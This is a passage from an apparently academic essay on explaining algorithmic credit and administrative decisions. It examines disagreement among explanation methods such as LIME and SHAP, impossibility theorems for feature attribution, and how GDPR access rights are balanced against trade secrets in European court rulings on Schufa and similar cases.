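Using different methods adds to the disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan. The interviewees cared about the top factors, their order and their direction, but hardly about the exact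 numbers, because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures, such as the proportion of top factors that two explanations share. They then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across all the kinds of model they tested.

They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They could at least see both explanations, whereas a refused applicant usually gets only one and cannot know that another method would have produced a different reason.

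How much this matters depends on how many factors the controller reports. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP (the standard tool for computing Shapley values) on a credit-risk model. The two tools' lists of the top ten factors overlapped by 80%, but the order differed. LIME's most important factor, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. An applicant given all ten factors would learn much the same from either tool, but an applicant given only the main factor would get a different one from each.

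Agreement between methods doesn't prove them right, because methods built on similar assumptions can share a mistake. *XALIGN* (2026) compares explanations on German credit data covering 1,000 applicants. For one characteristic, three methods that score the importance of factors agreed with each other, while extracted rules pointed in the opposite direction. A controller also can't just adopt the best method, because no method was best in all conditions in the tests in *AGOP-IxG* (2026). That paper recommends measuring a method's accuracy instead of trusting its reputation, and warns that "plausible-sounding but inaccurate" explanations do particular harm when people use them to contest decisions.

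Even with a single method, the explanation depends on which model the controller chose. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets, looking only at pairs that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of the pairs, the rankings of the factors differed substantially, with a rank correlation below 0.5 (identical rankings have a correlation of 1). Models of the same kind mostly agreed, and the large differences arose between kinds, such as decision trees and linear formulas. A tree can let the effect of education depend on experience, but a linear formula gives each a fixed weight. In the paper's illustration, two models rate a defendant as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

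Both explanations may still be correct. The two models may reach the same result in different ways, and the defendant has a right to know how the court's software reached it. But this limits what people can conclude from an explanation. If a bank tells an applicant it refused her because of her debts, she learns something about that bank's model, but another bank with an equally accurate model might refuse her for a different reason.

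### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Brkan and Bonnet wrote that, as far as they knew, "there are no general impossibility results" in explainable AI. Such a result is a formal proof that a certain kind of computation cannot solve a certain problem. Their example is Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof that neural networks without hidden layers can learn only very simple distinctions. Two sets of theorems from 2022 come close to such a result for explainable AI.

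In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods with two properties. The first, completeness, is that the contributions of all factors add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the reference cases. The second, linearity, is that if the factors affect the output independently of each other, each factor's contribution is the same as if the method had been applied to that factor alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

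The problem arises even in a model whose only factor is income. Suppose the applicant has an income of 30 and a score of 35, and the reference applicant has an income of 40 and a score of 45. Completeness requires income's contribution to be 35 − 45 = −10. In one model, the score rises steadily between the two incomes, so earning 31 would give the applicant a score of 36. In another, the score first dips, so earning 31 would give her only 33. The contribution is −10 in both models, so she cannot tell from it whether a small raise would help or hurt.

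Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any factor and any applicant if the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are. Suppose that someone uses the contributions to judge whether raising a factor would raise or lower the score. Let the specificity be the probability of recognising a rise and the sensitivity the probability of recognising a fall, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the person uses,

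specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so nobody can guarantee a better result than a coin toss from the contributions alone.

The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so explanations might work better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five made up of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They checked whether the explanations showed which direction of change would raise the output and which factors the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other methods that rely only on the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on the tables, though not reliably, and no method did well on the images.

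The theorem does not make explanation impossible. Bilodeau and colleagues write that "general impossibility results are unobtainable", because most methods describe linear models correctly. One simple way around the theorem is to run the model on many variations of the case and look at the outputs. They calculate that, for a model that uses ten factors and whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which changing a factor by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A bank could probably do that many runs for a contested loan.

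The second set of theorems also covers counterfactuals. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some models no method can meet two seemingly reasonable requirements at once. The first is that an explanation should point towards a change that would get the person a better result, if one is within reach. The second is that two people who differ only slightly should not get very different explanations.

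Fokkema and colleagues use the example of a program that checks passport-style photos and accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Van Erven had tried to get a transport card for the Dutch railways and could not work out what was wrong with his picture. If the person is slightly brighter than the background, the obvious advice is to darken the background, and if the person is slightly darker, the advice is to lighten it. If the first picture gradually changes into the second, advice that changes just as gradually must at some point be "do nothing". But the program rejects that picture too, and either darkening or lightening the background would have fixed it. When they tried LIME, SHAP and several other methods on such a picture, none gave useful advice.

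Counterfactuals always point to a change that works, so they are the explanations that can change abruptly between similar people. That seems tolerable. The advice is true for each person, and the GDPR does not say that similar people must receive similar explanations, although two neighbours who compare their letters may find them arbitrary. Fokkema and colleagues also think that useful advice should come first, and they suggest giving people several options instead of one, which makes the abrupt changes less of a problem. In linear models like the constructed bank's, giving useful advice need not conflict with giving similar people similar explanations.

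The statement in the article is therefore still literally true, since no theorem rules out explaining algorithmic decisions in general. But the ratings need correcting. Brkan and Bonnet grade LIME and Shapley values together as "local explanation". For a neural network, Shapley values correctly divide up a difference between scores, but they are not a safe basis for telling an applicant what would change the decision. Counterfactuals are much safer for this purpose, provided that the controller runs the model on the altered application and confirms that the result changes.

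### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A points table or a short list of rules is its own explanation, which is faithful because it is what the model computes. Chung and colleagues similarly observe that a complete explanation of a black box, if there were one, could replace the model.

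Brkan and Bonnet find the idea interesting but say it depends on whether suitable models exist for the task and whether companies and public authorities are willing to use them. They write that forcing these organizations to use a particular model for the sake of explainability might seem disproportionate.

France has already moved partly in this direction for public authorities. Kirat and colleagues report that in June 2018 the French Constitutional Council barred the administration from basing an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's supervision and approval. They think this seems to limit the use of deep learning, though a network that stops learning before it is used might well be allowed. The American rule that lenders must give specific principal reasons for refusing credit lets lenders choose their model, but Chung and colleagues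 think it excludes black boxes from which nobody can isolate the main factors. A law can thus require a result that some models cannot deliver, without prescribing any model, which answers much of the worry about proportionality.

The remaining worry is about accuracy. Gyevnar and colleagues state that interpretable models are usually less accurate, but they do not measure by how much, and the difference probably depends on the data. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks they trained on tables were often quite simple, which would explain why LIME did better there than on images. Thackshanaramana's comparisons also show that a linear formula and a complicated set of trees can make the same predictions, although the study selected pairs for agreement and so cannot show how often this happens. Credit records are tables, and a bank can measure the difference in accuracy by training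 both kinds of model on its own records. If the simple one predicts repayment about as well, requiring it would hardly be disproportionate.

Even a simple model has to be explained to the applicant, because the weights of a linear formula probably mean nothing to a layperson, as Gyevnar and colleagues note. Simplicity also doesn't guarantee that people will notice errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes.

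## Explaining a decision when the algorithm is secret

A points table is the easiest model to explain and to copy, so a company that uses one has a reason to keep it secret. Brkan and Bonnet examine whether trade secrets, classified information, patents and copyright are legal obstacles to an explanation, and they treat only the first two as serious.

### Trade secrets against data protection

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Algorithms can meet these conditions. Google's basic method of ranking pages by the links between them is public knowledge, but Google does not reveal how it weighs links against traffic and other criteria.

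Neither the GDPR nor the Trade Secrets Directive settles which of them takes precedence. Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislators restrict people's rights to protect "the rights and freedoms of others", and under Recital 63, access should not adversely affect trade secrets. A bank can therefore cite the GDPR to defend its secret, although it may not refuse all information on that ground. The Trade Secrets Directive makes an exception for legitimate interests that EU or national law recognises, and under its Recital 35 it should not affect people's access to their own data, so the applicant can cite it against the bank.

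The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé argued in 2017 that data protection prevails over trade secrets. Brkan and Bonnet object that a company could then never protect a trade secret when it explains a decision. But they also argue that most explanations need not reveal the secret. If so, giving priority to data protection would usually leave trade secrets protected, which makes their objection much weaker.

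### Explaining without revealing

How much a company reveals about a secret algorithm depends on the scope of the explanation. Brkan and Bonnet say that explaining the algorithm's entire logic would reveal the secret, but naming the main factor in a decision would not.

The bank in the constructed example can tell the refused applicant that her postcode counted against her without revealing any weights. A more informative letter could reveal them. Suppose the bank lists what she would have scored without each item: 45 without the listed postcode, 50 without her debts of 5, and −25 without her income of 30. She knows that she scored 35, so if she guesses that the formula is linear, she can work out all three weights by subtraction and division. Real models are rarely this simple, but a competitor could collect letters from many customers to learn how one works. Brkan and Bonnet consider each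 explanation on its own and overlook what many explanations could reveal together.

Brkan and Bonnet also think it matters who examines the algorithm. A company that writes its own explanation does not unlawfully reveal anything. A court could examine the algorithm directly, for instance in a discrimination case, if everyone involved keeps it confidential. They rely here on Article 9 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which covers proceedings about the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret. A discrimination case is not obviously one of those, and they defend their reading only in a footnote.

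Finally, the directive lets people discover a secret by observing, taking apart or testing a publicly available product. Anyone may try to reverse engineer Google's search algorithm, though frequent changes make this difficult. Brkan and Bonnet infer that black-box testing, which does not need the code, is also lawful, and they rate the legal obstacles "Easy" to overcome for all three black-box types.

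But a bank's internal scoring model is not available to the public as a search engine is. Anyone can type thousands of queries into Google, whereas a loan applicant cannot send thousands of applications with invented incomes, and lying in even one may be a crime. The directive also permits people to test a product they lawfully possess, but the applicant does not possess the model, and a lender that licenses one may have agreed not to probe it.

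The "Easy" rating is right if the controller does the testing, since a company cannot infringe its own secret. But the applicant then has to trust the company's account of its own model. A lender that buys scores from an agency may be unable to run the tests unless the agency cooperates.

Property checking is rated "Difficult" because the tool needs code or a specification that the company wants to keep secret. This rating also depends on who does the checking. The bank could prove a property of its own code and publish only the result, or a court could appoint an expert bound by confidentiality.

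Brkan and Bonnet rate both interpretable traces and arguments for and against a decision "Moderate", although they see little danger to secrets in either. Their reservation is again that these explanations need a specially designed system, which the law can hardly force on a company. They had already counted this under technical feasibility, so both types deserve a better rating on secrecy alone. The law has also become more demanding about design. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, though it leaves the method open.

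### The secrecy ruling in Dun & Bradstreet

In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a controller claiming a trade secret must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court weighs the interests in each case and decides what the person may see. The same applies to information that contains other people's personal data, which might include the list of comparable scores that the Viennese court's expert wanted.

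Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR precludes such a provision, because EU law requires the competing interests to be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A general rule that data protection always takes precedence over trade secrets also seems to conflict with this reasoning, so the judgment does not support Malgieri and Comandé either.

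Like the Court of Justice, Brkan and Bonnet wanted to balance the interests, keep the explanation narrow and let a court examine the algorithm in confidence. But they argued only that a court should be allowed to examine it, whereas the Court of Justice obliges the controller to submit the information. The Court also gave this role to data protection authorities, whose staff are bound by professional secrecy and to whom people can complain without suing. It did not need to stretch Article 9, because it relied on its own earlier case law on personal data as court evidence. Reverse engineering plays no part in the judgment.

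The applicant still cannot challenge evidence that she cannot see. The Viennese court had asked what rights she must have if only the judge sees the secret, and the Court of Justice did not list any. In litigation about stolen trade secrets, by contrast, at least one person from each side and that side's lawyer must have access to the documents. It is also unclear when companies should consult the authority. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes over this and over how they should do it, as well as more work for the authorities.

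### What national courts have made of it

Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It said that it would treat the Austrian exclusion as contrary to EU law, and that companies claiming a secret would have to submit it for balancing. It also warned that it could fine companies that failed to explain or cooperate.

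On 28 May 2025, the Federal Administrative Court in Vienna applied the ruling to another complaint against a credit agency, made in December 2018. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency claimed a trade secret but never submitted the information, despite the court's repeated requests. The court rejected the claim and gave the agency four weeks to explain its scoring. It also emerged during the case that the agency had sent companies scores it had previously denied having.

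In 2014, as Blasek (2025) summarises, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled under the old data protection act that the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups were trade secrets, and that they took precedence over transparency. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a judgment of the regional court in Bayreuth, departs from this. A woman had applied to several banks for consumer loans of around 3,000 euros, and all of them had refused. The court ordered Schufa to tell her, for each item of data, what her score would have been without it. If several similar items make no difference individually, Schufa has to leave them out together. For example, if either of two unpaid bills would be enough to lower her score, removing just one would wrongly suggest that the bills had no effect.

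The court saw no threat to Schufa's secrets. It reasoned that a list of altered scores would help the woman without letting anyone rebuild the system, whereas the formula would be useless to her and valuable to competitors. But a letter with such a list would reveal the constructed bank's formula, so this argument holds only if the model is complicated enough. The court's stronger reason is that Schufa's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many companies that regularly supply it with data, which a competitor cannot copy from a letter.

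In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided the case that had led to *SCHUFA Holding*. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a 137-page judgment that found Schufa had not adequately explained a score of 85.96%. Abstract information is not enough, according to the summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, and the Hessian data protection commissioner must act against Schufa but may choose how.

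Secrecy has thus become a weaker defence, and agencies now succeed more often by arguing that they made no automated decision. Under *SCHUFA Holding*, a score counts as an automated decision only if the lender drew strongly on it, but the applicant cannot see how the lender decided. OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court, placed the burden of proof on the applicant, reasoning that the agency cannot see how the lender decided either. The Bayreuth court had instead presumed that companies that pay for a score rely on it, unless the agency shows otherwise.

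The highest courts have since taken positions in between. Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court had found that a bad score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments, but not that this had happened to him. The possibility alone does not entitle anyone to an explanation. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that on the same day the judges held that the general economic statistics in a scoring model are not personal data. They left open whether an agency must disclose these statistics as part of the logic involved.

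On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice partly set aside four judgments concerning Schufa, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that a court in Dresden must hear the cases again. Schufa had already given the plaintiffs tables of their scores and the types of data behind them, but they wanted to know how it calculated the scores (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026). Their claim depends on whether a company based its decision mainly on the score (Nicolas, *SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026). Schufa owes them nothing more for now, but Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts", 2026) calls the rulings a dangerous precedent. Someone may indeed have to be turned down for a flat before she can get the explanation she needs to correct a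 bad score.

### Secrets of the state

Public authorities can have stronger reasons for secrecy than companies. The EU classifies information by how much harm its release would do, from "EU restricted" to "EU top secret". Brkan and Bonnet accept that an army need not reveal an algorithm that plans a classified operation. But they find it hard to see how an algorithm could be classified if the information it handles is not, and they warn authorities against using classification to hide how they make decisions.

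Brkan and Bonnet give two examples of government algorithms that were kept secret although, as far as they knew, neither was classified. The Dutch system SyRI combined data from different authorities to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. In France, the algorithm that assigned school leavers to universities remained secret until a high school association obtained information about it. Brkan and Bonnet would weigh privacy against the prevention of fraud in the Dutch case and against the confidentiality of admissions deliberations in the French one.

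SyRI, the Dutch state's fraud detection system, is a harder case than Brkan and Bonnet's rule suggests. The algorithm itself is sensitive, because people who know what it looks for can avoid detection. The state made this argument, but it also withheld the risk model from the judges, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to privacy. The state might have done better if it had let the judges examine the model in confidence, as the Court of Justice now requires of controllers that claim a trade secret.

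France has a stricter rule for its public bodies, set out in the Constitutional Council's decision of June 2018, which also restricts algorithms that revise their own rules. No authority may base an individual decision solely on an algorithm whose principles it cannot disclose without harming interests such as defence or public security. Nobody has to weigh the secret against the person's rights, because the authority must either disclose the principles or involve a human. The weakness is again the word "solely", since an authority may be able to keep the algorithm secret by having an official review the output.

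French universities benefited from this in a second decision in April 2020. Many use their own algorithms to pre-sort applications, and a student union demanded access to those algorithms. The Constitutional Council let the universities keep their deliberations confidential, partly because the decisions were not fully automated. But it required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to state to what extent it had used an algorithm.

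### Patents and copyright

Brkan and Bonnet dismiss patents as an obstacle to explanation because the European Patent Convention treats an algorithm as a mathematical method, which nobody can patent unless it serves a technical purpose. The European Patent Office has refused patents on algorithms for sorting documents and planning routes. Brkan and Bonnet's conclusion is right, but a simpler argument also covers algorithms that can be patented. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, and the patent restricts others from using the invention but not from describing it.

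Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote a program but not the ideas behind it. The hypothetical bank could claim copyright in its source code, but not in the rule that a listed postcode costs ten points. Some Italian judgments have treated algorithms as copyrighted, but in 2017 an administrative court in Rome still ordered the education ministry to hand over the source code of software that had assigned teachers to schools.
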